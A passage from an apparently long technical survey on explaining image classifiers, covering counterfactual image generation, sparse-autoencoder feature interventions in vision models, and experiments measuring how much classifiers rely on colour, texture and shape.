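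The experts could see some changes in the animations but could not describe or explain them. A large enough change to a coordinate could also make the picture unrealistic. Lang and colleagues note that StyleGAN works well on standardised images but can perform poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary a lot.

The computing needed for training is another obstacle. The original researchers told van de Geijn and colleagues that training took about a week on eight graphics processors, and every new domain needs its own training. The replication confirmed the top age traits, but only with the one trained model that Google had released. When the team trained a small version on handwritten digits, the training was unstable. They never got to test what classifier-specific training adds, so the comparison in the table relies on the original experiments.

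### What has replaced StylEx

In *Looking in the Mirror* (2025), Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues argue that a separate encoder, like StylEx's, may represent images differently from the classifier. Their method instead uses the classifier's final activations as the representation and trains only the network that turns them back into an image.

The method reflects the original image's position across the decision boundary. The lemon has yellowness y = 0.9 and the boundary is at 0.5, so its reflection is at y = 0.1, where the classifier gives "lime" the same 92% it gave "lemon" for the original. The method draws pictures at points along the straight line from the original to the reflection, so a viewer can watch the class change.

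The change that first flips the classifier's decision is not always a trait. For handwritten digits, the first flipped picture showed small, sensible changes to the strokes, and for a T-shirt being turned into a pullover, it showed added sleeves. But for the other clothing pairs and for blood cells, Chowdhury and colleagues judged the first flipped pictures to be adversarial examples, and visible changes appeared only further along the line.

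To detect hidden patterns, they blurred the finished pictures and classified them again. On digits, 99% of their first flipped pictures kept the new class, compared with 61% to 79% for three other methods that had also flipped every picture before blurring. The test is useful but not sufficient, because the clothing and blood-cell pictures that they called adversarial also kept their new class 99% of the time after blurring. The experiments covered only ResNets.

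*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026), *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) and *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) use existing generators instead of training one for each classifier. In outline, *CLEAR* compresses the photograph, mixes the result with 40% noise, and uses a pretrained generator to remove the noise in 20 steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient adds a push towards the target class. The method weakens any part of this push that opposes the generator's own direction, and weakens it more when the conflict is sharper.

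This method flips the classifier's decision between smiling and not smiling for 99.6% of faces, between young and old for 100%, and between the two classes for at least 99.9% of images in three pairs of ImageNet classes, including sorrel horses and zebras. In the same comparison, DiME, an early method of this family, flips the decision for 97% of the faces and none of the ImageNet images. These rates are not comparable with StylEx's 25% for cats and dogs, because StylEx could change only ten coordinates by a fixed amount, while the newer methods can redraw whatever the classifier responds to.

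A high flip rate also doesn't show which part of the redrawing changed the classifier's decision. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* gives the example of a photograph of a jay edited until the classifier labels it "bulbul". The result looks realistic, but it is nearly impossible to say why the class changed. Several methods therefore confine the edit to a region. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) first edits a compressed version of the picture until the class flips, and uses the gradients to identify places in the picture. It then starts again and edits only those places.

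An optional penalty, computed with a sparse autoencoder, discourages the second edit from changing many learned features at once. On faces, the method changes the classifier's decision on 97.7% to 100% of images, though most competing methods produce more realistic images. It adds stripes to a sorrel horse and some brown to a zebra. In one of its tests, editing raw pixels without limiting the edit to a region flipped the decision on 99 of 100 horse and zebra images, the same as the full method, but left obvious artefacts, so flip rates this high don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

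Confining the edit to a fixed region can hide the effect of colour in particular. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that a penalty on the number of altered pixels would rule out simple global changes, such as a change in lighting. A fixed region has much the same effect. If a classifier relies on the overall tint of a picture, an edit confined to the animal's head will not reveal this.

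Most of these methods have also given up what was distinctive about StylEx, the list of separate traits. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that existing methods mostly have no way to show several different reasons for one decision, except to run again from a different random start. For someone who wants to know whether the ears or the mouth made the difference, the 2021 system still gives the more direct answer. (Software agents that request one named edit at a time are another route.)

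*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) does without a generator. It divides a photograph's activations into a 7 by 7 grid and replaces cells one at a time with cells from real photographs of the target class, until the predicted class changes. A second network steers the search towards swaps between matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. To turn a sacred kingfisher into a stork-billed kingfisher, the method replaced the beak and the forehead, and the colour of the beak mattered most. The resulting combination exists only as activations, and perhaps no photograph would produce it.

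## Switching off a colour feature inside a vision transformer

Repainting a blue bird grey in a photograph can change more than its colour, so researchers also try leaving the photograph as it is and turning down a feature that represents colour inside the network. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for such a feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

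The CLIP model in the bird examples below represents each patch of a picture as a list of 768 numbers. An SAE is trained to rewrite that list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. Each entry in the long list is a feature. Ideally, each nonzero entry will match something a person can name, such as blue feathers.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the simplest version as two formulas. With a for the original list and f for the list of features, they are

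f = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D f + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and training adjusts all four. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, a fixed list of numbers the same length as a. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's current value, then adds the results and c to get the rebuilt list â.

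Training minimises

loss = (sum of squared differences between a and â) + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term is small when the SAE rebuilds the activations accurately, and the second is small when few features are active. If λ is zero, the SAE can copy its input without finding anything meaningful, and if λ is very large, the SAE switches every feature off. The SAE could also lower the penalty without making the features any sparser, by making every feature tiny and every direction long. A common fix is to rescale each direction to length 1 after every training step.

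Other versions control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest features and sets the rest to zero, and a gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. Olson and co-authors trained all three kinds on DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet, and found that the choice made little difference to classification.

An SAE is trained without labels for traits such as blue or classes such as jay, but its features keep most of what a classifier needs. When Olson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features instead of the model's final activations, ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2 and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP, but fell from 80.1% to 78.3% for the ResNet. These classifiers are probes, so they don't show that the original model's decisions depend on any one feature.

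### Changing one feature

The team that found CLIP's Brazil feature used the same tool to change a classifier's decisions about birds. They trained an SAE on 100 million patch activations from the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers, using ImageNet photographs. The SAE had 24,576 features, 32 for each number in a patch's activation vector. To build the classifier, they left CLIP unchanged and trained a linear layer on its final class token to recognise the bird species in CUB. The classifier was 79.9% accurate.

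The intervention has six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the first eleven layers and record the activations a of each patch.
2. Encode a to get the features f.
3. Decode f to get the rebuilt list â, and record the error, e = a − â.
4. Change the chosen feature, for example to zero, and leave the others alone. This gives f′.
5. Decode f′ and add the error e, which gives a′.
6. Put a′ in place of a, run the rest of the network, and compare the predicted class with the original one.

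An invented patch with only three numbers shows what happens. Let a = (1.5, 0.8, 1.7), and let the constants b and c be zero. The encoder returns 2 for a "blue feathers" feature with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), 1 for a "pale belly" feature with direction (0, 1, 0), and 0 for everything else. Then

â = 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.2, 1.0, 1.6)

e = a − â = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1)

During training, this patch would add 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 to the loss for inaccuracy and 3λ for its active features.

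Suppose the classifier computes its decision directly from these three numbers, and the logit for blue jay minus the logit for Clark's nutcracker is a₁ − a₂ + a₃. For the original patch, this difference is 1.5 − 0.8 + 1.7 = 2.4, which gives blue jay a probability of about 92%. Setting "blue feathers" to 0 changes the decoder's output to (0, 1, 0), and adding the error gives a′ = (0.3, 0.8, 0.1). The difference is now −0.4, so the probability of blue jay falls to about 40% and the classifier predicts Clark's nutcracker.

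The error matters more in a milder edit. If "blue feathers" goes from 2 down to 0.5, then a′ = (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) and the difference is 0.3, so the bird is still a blue jay. Without the error, the list would be (0.3, 1.0, 0.4) and the difference −0.3, and the class would change. The SAE's inaccuracy costs 0.6 by itself, and anyone who left the error out would blame the colour for it. Adding it back cancels everything except the intended change:

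a′ = a + (new value − old value) × direction

In a real model, the SAE's reconstruction error can be large. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which chooses the class whose written name best matches the picture. When they replaced CLIP's final class token with an SAE's reconstruction of it and changed nothing else, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 56.6% to 36.3%. A researcher who switched off a feature in that setting without adding the error back would see many decisions change because of the error, not the feature.

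Restoring the error has a drawback too, because any information about blue that the SAE missed is in e and gets added back. Setting the feature to zero therefore removes only what the SAE found, which may be less than all the colour information in the network.

### From blue jay to Clark's nutcracker

In the main example, the researchers selected a blue jay's wing in a photograph, and their software listed the features most active there, with example patches from other photographs. One feature consistently responded to similar blue plumage. When the researchers lowered its activation, the predicted class changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

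The researchers give three more examples. Lowering a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird, which has a yellow chest, to grey kingbird, which has a grey one. Lowering a "red feathers" feature changed it from purple finch to field sparrow, which has similar bands on its wings but no red. Lowering a feature that responds to necklace-like markings changed the prediction from Canada warbler, which has a black necklace across its chest, to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

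In all four cases, the new class is the one a birdwatcher might choose if the trait disappeared. The new species lacks exactly that trait, which is stronger evidence than resemblance alone, because a randomly damaged classifier will often confuse similar species anyway.

But these are four chosen photographs, and the paper doesn't report how often lowering a feature changes the class. The blue jay case therefore shows only that lowering one colour feature can change it. A stronger test would lower "blue feathers" in every CUB photograph of a blue jay, then lower some other active feature by the same amount and compare how often the class changes. Measuring how much classifiers depend on colour across whole datasets takes different experiments. The size of the push also matters, because the software lets a user push a feature below zero, which goes further than removing it. In the three-number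 example, setting "blue feathers" to −1 would move the difference to −1.8, a much larger effect than setting it to zero.

The same team also tested whether such edits affect only the intended trait. They had a classifier on top of DINOv2 label every patch of a scene, then lowered a "sand" feature in all the patches at once. The labels of the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed. In another scene, lowering a "car" feature removed the cars but also a van, so the name "car" was too narrow for that feature.

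### Whether the feature means blue

The name "blue feathers" is also a person's interpretation of some example patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that attention mixes information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature is most active may only co-occur with the cause of the activation. By the eleventh layer, a patch on the wing also contains information from the head, the tail and the branch the bird is sitting on.

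A feature may also represent a whole category rather than a trait. In a late layer of DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that each responded to all the ImageNet classes in a broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to no others. If the "blue feathers" feature represented jays, it would be unsurprising that lowering it made the classifier less likely to answer "blue jay". The examples of blue plumage from elsewhere in the dataset are evidence against this, but they leave open what else the feature might represent.

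The hardest alternatives to rule out are traits that appear in the same patches as the colour. A blue jay's wing has black bars as well as blue feathers, and Clark's nutcracker has neither. If the feature responded to the bars instead of the blue, lowering it could change the class in the same way, and the example patches might look much the same.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, call such features confounded. They show two features active in the same regions of nearly identical bird photographs, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Their method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention, separates them by turning the changed activations back into a picture.

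It works on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two recent vision transformers. The edit to a patch is the one from the three-number example, written with a multiplier γ:

a′ = a + (γ − 1) × value × direction

The method multiplies the feature's strength by γ, so γ = 0 removes the feature, γ = 1 leaves it unchanged, and γ = 4 makes it four times as strong. It edits only the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited patches pass through the transformer's last layer, and a decoder network then turns the resulting activations into an image. A viewer can compare the images produced with the feature lowered and raised.

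One example is a colour feature. The photographs that activated it most showed birds with pale tail feathers, but it could have been responding to the tail's pose or prominence, or to the fact that the bird was flying. In the redrawn pictures, raising the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it responds to colour.

### How well the redrawn pictures work

Gu and colleagues tested whether the pictures help by giving a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a feature and asking which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. For each combination of dataset and vision model, they used 1,000 features with five pairs of photographs each. To make the task hard, they chose pairs that were more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, even though the feature's activation in one photograph was less than 15% of its activation in the other.

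These are the results for DINOv3, in per cent. NABirds is another set of bird photographs, and "Cars" contains models of car.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| High-activation photographs | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High, plus redrawn pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High and low-activation photographs | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
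| High and low, plus redrawn pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The redrawn pictures raised accuracy on NABirds from 73.0% to 74.8%, or 90 more correct answers in 5,000. With both high and low examples available, they helped in seven of the eight combinations tested, including those with SigLIP 2, and hurt slightly on ImageNet with DINOv3. The gain is real but small. Adding photographs in which the feature is inactive, which needs no intervention, raised accuracy on NABirds by 6.7 points. Even with all the evidence together, the language model was wrong about a quarter of the time, so either many features remain ambiguous or the model is not very good at this task.

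Written descriptions did worst of all on the three specialised datasets. A short label like "blue feathers" seems to lose much of what the example photographs show.

Another check was to feed the redrawn picture back into the vision model and see whether the feature had become stronger or weaker, as intended. For features of single patches, it changed in the right direction 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. In the remaining cases, the error may come from the decoder or the SAE, but either way the picture is an unreliable guide to what the feature means.

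Features of the whole image did better, at 87.0%. These come from a separate SAE trained on the class token, and since the decoder can draw only from patches, Gu and colleagues had to reach them indirectly. They first computed the gradient g at each patch, the direction in which a small change to the patch raises the whole-image feature fastest. For a patch feature with direction d, the sensitivity is

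q = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

The method multiplies q by the patch feature's current value, takes the absolute value, and sums the results over the important patches. A patch feature scores highly only if it is present in the picture and influences the whole-image feature. The method then pushes the patches along a combination of the highest-scoring features. In one example, this gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

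Pushing the patches straight along the gradient is simpler, but it resembles an adversarial attack, since it changes the activations greatly without adding the corresponding trait to the picture. At one strength, this push raised the whole-image feature by 342.5 inside the network, but after the picture was decoded and fed back into the vision model, the feature was 18.5 *lower* than at the start. A push of the same size along a combination of 256 patch features raised it by only 99.8 inside the network, but 33.9 of that remained after the same steps.

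Lowering a feature inside CLIP changed the blue jay's predicted class, but nobody has shown that a picture generated from the altered activations would look like a less blue bird, or that the classifier would call that picture a nutcracker.

A feature can combine several traits even when the picture of it is consistent. Raising one whole-image feature made car headlights both taller and brighter, so calling it a brightness feature would be wrong. These experiments help establish what a feature represents, but they don't measure how often changing it flips the class. To learn whether a classifier relies on the feature, a researcher would still have to change it and see whether the class changes.

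### When switching off a feature changes nothing

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) did measure the class, and its results were very different from those in the bird examples. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the network's last set of activations, a 7-by-7 grid, and picked eight features that looked recognisable, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. The tests of each feature used the 50 patches that activated it most.

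Sharma then compared switching off the feature with blurring the part of the photograph where it was active.

| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's logit | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature off at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature off at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| One patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| 3 by 3 patches blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 by 3 patches blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

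Sharma measured the effect of switching off features against a run in which the SAE rebuilt the activations and nothing else changed, so the figures exclude the effect of the SAE's inaccuracy. Switching off a random feature had almost no effect on the logit. The drop of 0.098 is therefore specific to the chosen features, but it is far too small to change any decision.

Blurring the area around a feature changed the predicted class about five times as often as blurring a random area of the same size. The rate ranged from 4% for the rear landing gear of a Boeing 737 to 54% for a feature that mostly responded to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing.

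Blurring, however, removes more than switching off a feature does. Nine of the 49 positions cover nearly a fifth of the picture, and blurring them removes everything there, including parts unrelated to the feature. Sharma attributes the small effect of losing one feature to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features and positions. If several features all carry some information about landing gear, switching them off one at a time would make each look irrelevant even if the classifier relied heavily on landing gear. Sharma suggests testing this in future work by switching off the whole group together.

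Some of the features were also closer to classes than to traits. For three of the eight, the 50 strongest patches all came from a single family, such as the Boeing 747. The 747 feature had the largest effect of the eight, but it was only 0.237.

These results do not contradict the blue jay example, which shows only that a flip is possible, and Sharma tested just eight features in one network. The traits also differ. A bird's plumage covers many patches and may be the main difference between two species, while landing gear is small and leaves the rest of the aircraft to identify it by. Still, Sharma's is the only one of these experiments that reports how often switching off a feature changes the class, and it found no changes, so the bird examples may not be typical.

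### Strengthening features without labels

Chatzoudis and colleagues use an SAE to make a classifier more accurate rather than to explain it. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, encodes CLIP's final class token, multiplies all its active features by the same factor, and adds the resulting change to the original activations. It then rescales the sum to the length of the original activations. The method needs no labels to train the SAE or choose the features.

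With a CLIP model that uses 16-pixel patches, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 68.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, and from 55.1% to 56.1% on CUB. But an SAE trained on a mixture of three datasets lowered accuracy on CUB by 5.8 points. It rebuilt the bird activations less accurately than if it had used the average activation for every picture. The researchers therefore recommend skipping the intervention for any picture whose activations the SAE rebuilds poorly.

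It is tempting to read the gains as evidence that the features are the traits CLIP ought to use. The method's own mathematics suggests a duller explanation. Before rescaling, the steered activations are

a + α(a − c) + α(â − a)

where α is the strength of the push and c is close to the average activation over the training pictures. The last term is the SAE's inaccuracy. If the SAE were perfect, that term would vanish, leaving a push away from the average, and anyone could compute that push without knowing a single feature. Exaggerating whatever makes a picture unusual seems to help CLIP, but the gain says little about blue feathers or any other particular trait.

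Choosing the right features might help much more. In a further experiment, the researchers used the true labels of 50 similar training pictures to decide which features to strengthen and which to weaken for each test picture. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 21.4 points. They conclude that SAEs contain useful features, but that the features most useful for rebuilding an activation are often not the ones that separate the classes. Most of the gain probably came from the labels, since the same procedure applied directly to CLIP's activations, without an SAE, raised accuracy by 20.2 points.

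### Features for quantity in an image generator

Most of the bird examples involve colour, and none of their features represents a number of parts. The closest example comes from a 2024 experiment with an image generator. A researcher trained an SAE on CLIP's whole-image activations for 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, changed features, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and generated a picture from the result. Users could change how many of the subject appeared, and raising one feature produced three of something.

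In a random sample of 200 features, a person judged that 88% of the edited pictures clearly showed the intended change. But to make these pictures, the researcher set each feature to 7.5 times the highest activation that any photograph in the data had produced.

The experiment suggests that CLIP's activations carry information about quantity, and that an SAE can isolate some of it well enough for a generator to use. But a generator has no classes, so the experiment could not show a change of class. A classifier built on the same activations to tell tricycles from bicycles could give the "three" feature a weight of zero and use the shape of the frame instead. Quantity in these pictures also meant the number of subjects, such as three birds, not the number of wheels on one vehicle or legs on one animal.

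## How much classifiers depend on colour

Lowering the "blue feathers" feature changed how the classifier labelled one photo of a jay. Researchers have tested how much classifiers depend on colour more generally by recolouring objects, turning whole datasets grey, and rotating every colour in a picture. The results depend heavily on the kind of picture and the type of change.

### Maples and oaks

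In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) found a colour dependence while studying which classes a network mixes up. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and drew its errors as a graph, with an arrow from each class to the classes the network mistook it for. Maples and oaks were strongly linked. Many maples in the dataset were red or yellow and most oaks were green, so the researchers suspected that the network was using leaf colour.

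To test this, they recoloured five maples and five oaks by hand in an image editor.

| Photographs | New leaf colour | Class before | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two maples | Green | Maple | Oak |
| One maple | Green | Maple | Willow |
| One maple | Autumn | Oak (wrong) | Maple |
| One maple | Autumn | Maple | Maple |
| Two oaks | Autumn | Oak | Maple |
| Three oaks | Autumn | Oak | Oak |

The class changed in six of the ten pictures. In the other four, the probability of maple still rose, although only from 14.62% to 15.67% for the maple among them. All seven pictures given autumn colours moved towards maple, and all three given green leaves moved away from it. Random damage from the editing would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

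The flip rate is much less certain. Even if the ten pictures were a random sample, six flips would be compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. Nobody knows how strongly this network relied on leaf colour, unlike with test models deliberately trained to depend on a colour. The network already confused the two classes, so a fairly small change may have been enough to flip its decision.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

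In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much classifiers depend on different kinds of information across whole sets of pictures. Their method, controlled suppression, removes or weakens one kind of information in every picture and measures how much accuracy remains.

The experiment removed colour by turning the pictures grey. It weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. It disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape).

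The experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, bird and aeroplane. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then picked a category, and 12 networks classified the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained for people and five of the networks.

| | No colour | Weaker texture | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
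|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 |
| Vision transformer | 97.7 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP | 98.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

People hardly needed colour, and the networks needed it a little. All 12 networks performed better without colour than with weakened texture. Training also matters, since the two ResNet-50s have the same design but very different results for local shape.

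Comparing the columns directly is risky because the methods don't remove equal amounts. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Local shape may therefore look more important than texture partly because more of it was removed. The result for colour doesn't have this problem. Turning a picture grey removes all of its hue, yet this hurt the networks' performance less than removing half of the texture did.

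The choice of pictures probably makes colour look less important than it is. People don't need colour to tell a dog from an aeroplane, and most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. When the researchers examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, texture mattered more than colour in 77.6% of them, and colour mattered at least as much in the other 22.4%. Colour reliance was unusually strong for some classes that few people would define by colour, including sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots.

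### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields: everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so the researchers put the results on a common scale:

relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For example, if there are ten equally likely classes and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the relative accuracy is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

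For everyday photographs, removing colour did little damage, while shuffling squares of the image did the most. For satellite images, removing colour caused noticeable losses and weakening the texture caused large ones, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns. For medical images, removing colour caused a substantial loss on most of the datasets. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey.

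Medical models rely on colour because much of the diagnosis depends on it. Laboratories stain tissue and blood to give different colours to structures that are otherwise hard to see, and dermatologists look at the colour of a mole. A small tissue sample also has no overall outline like that of a dog or a car, so models have less shape information to use.

Some of the difference between fields may come from training, because the everyday models were first trained on ImageNet while the medical and satellite models were trained from scratch. Everyday models trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of colour, and satellite models first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less performance when colour or texture was suppressed. The broad pattern across fields remained.

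The usefulness of colour varies even among ordinary photographs. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained separate networks on shape, texture and colour, then trained a small network to combine them. Colour contributed most for the birds in the CUB dataset, which makes sense because birds have similar shapes and all have feathers.

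Another test used 17 ImageNet classes that seemed to depend on colour. The colour network classified 82% of the colour-only pictures correctly, while people shown the same pictures classified 46.5% correctly. The comparison is unequal because the network trained on hundreds of examples per class and the people saw only two. Still, it suggests that colour contains more information than people normally use, and an ordinary classifier may not use all of it either.

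### The cue-conflict test

The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper contradicts a well-known claim from 2019, when Geirhos and other researchers introduced the cue-conflict test. Its pictures combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. There are 1,280 of them, made from 160 pictures that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. The score is

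shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People follow shape rather than texture in about 96% of counted answers. An ordinary ResNet-34 tested in 2026 did so in only 21%. Many researchers take such results to show that networks rely more on texture than on shape.

There are good reasons to test classifiers on images whose shape and texture suggest different classes. Shape and texture are confounded in ordinary photographs, and these images separate them. The gap between people and networks on this test is also very large. Suppression, which removes one trait at a time, can miss a preference for one trait over the other. For example, suppose a network decides between cat and elephant with the score 3t + s, where t is the texture and s is the shape. Each is +1 if it looks like a cat, −1 if it looks like an elephant and 0 if it is missing, and a positive total means "cat".

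An ordinary cat scores 4, with 3 from its texture and 1 from its shape. With the texture removed it scores 1, and the network still classifies it as a cat, so the suppression test records no loss. A cat with an elephant's skin scores −3 + 1 = −2, and the network classifies it as an elephant. Both results can be correct for the same network, because suppression tests whether the network needs a trait, while conflict tests which trait it follows when two point to different classes.

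Most criticisms of the test concern its images. Burgert and colleagues point out that the transferred "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline, so some of the apparent preference for texture could be a preference for colour. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

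Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the right shape for 4% of the pictures and the right texture for 21%. The usual scoring allows only a small set of answers, which raises these figures to 20% and 30%. The shape bias score also doesn't show how accurate a network is overall. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

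The replacement test uses 6,000 cleaner pictures in 20 categories, half of them chosen for distinctive shapes and half for distinctive textures. The test gives a network a credit of 1 for ranking the right class first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the old one.

The new pictures are better, but they no longer put two traits in conflict. The hypothetical cat-and-elephant network would recognise both a pure shape (score 1) and a pure texture (score 3), so it would look balanced even though it follows texture whenever the two disagree. The 2026 criticism makes the old scores hard to trust as measurements, and together with the suppression results it rules out the idea that networks ignore shape. Many networks may still follow an object's surface over its shape when the two conflict.

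### Rotating every colour

Hue rotation measures the effect of colour separately, which neither version of that test does. Hue is a colour's position on a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. The test shifts the hue of every pixel in a picture by the same angle.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the ImageNet test photographs in steps of 36°. They compared a standard ResNet-34 with versions trained differently. One learned partly from a network trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness but not colour. Another learned partly from a network given only the edges in each picture.

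The standard network's accuracy fell sharply at some hue angles, while the accuracy of the network with the event-camera teacher stayed nearly level. The hue column below gives the average over the nine hue-rotated versions, calculated from published averages that also include the unrotated pictures. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| ResNet-34 | Original pictures | Rotated hue | Grey |
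|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Edge-picture teacher | 71.2 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| Trained on stylised pictures too | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 66.0 | 48.9 | 49.5 |

Wrong colours hurt the standard network's accuracy slightly more than no colours did. On grey pictures, it kept about 84% of its accuracy, compared with 92% for the basic ResNet-50 on 16 broad categories. The networks differ, but the gap is probably mainly because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look alike and colour helps to separate them.

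The last two rows show that a network that prefers shape can still depend on colour. Of these networks, the one trained on adversarial examples had the highest shape bias on the cue-conflict test, 0.57, but also the largest loss when the colours changed. Training on stylised pictures doubled the shape bias to 0.43 but barely reduced the loss. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages the use of fine texture and may make a network rely more on the colour clues that remain.

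The loss can be much larger if the training pictures contain few colours. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-44 on synthetic pictures of solid shapes. It made no mistakes with the hues it had trained on, but its error rate was 51% after the researchers shifted the hue of the whole picture.

### Three changes that test different things

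Converting images to greyscale tests whether a classifier can recognise objects without colour, but it preserves differences in brightness. A ripe lemon, for example, is usually still paler than a lime. A grey picture may also produce activations associated with the object's usual colour, such as red for a strawberry. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict an object's usual colour from a vision model's activations, and tested them on grey pictures. The layers where the probes worked well tended to be those where the object was easy to recognise.

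Hue rotation tests how a classifier responds to wrong colours. A turn of 60° makes a yellow lemon green, which could change its class to lime, but it makes a green lime cyan, a colour no lime has. This is one reason the result depends on the angle. The rotation also changes the sky and the grass, so a drop in accuracy may come from the background rather than the object. It leaves black, white and grey areas unchanged, so it cannot show whether a classifier relies on a bird's black head.

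Recolouring one object, as in the maple test, is the only one of the three methods that tests a specific claim such as "green leaves make this tree an oak". Someone has to separate the object from its background and choose a new colour, and the result holds only for that colour. A classifier that does well on grey pictures by using shape could still switch from maple to oak when the leaves are recoloured green, because green leaves are evidence for oak that the grey pictures don't contain.

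### Colour scores for parts of a bird

A single accuracy figure can also hide differences within a classifier. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, studied ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares patches of a new photograph with stored patches from training photographs, called prototypes. They measured the importance of colour separately for each prototype. Their classifier had ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB and was 78.3% accurate.

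ProtoPNet works out the squared distance d between the activations of a prototype and those of the closest patch in the new photograph, and turns it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

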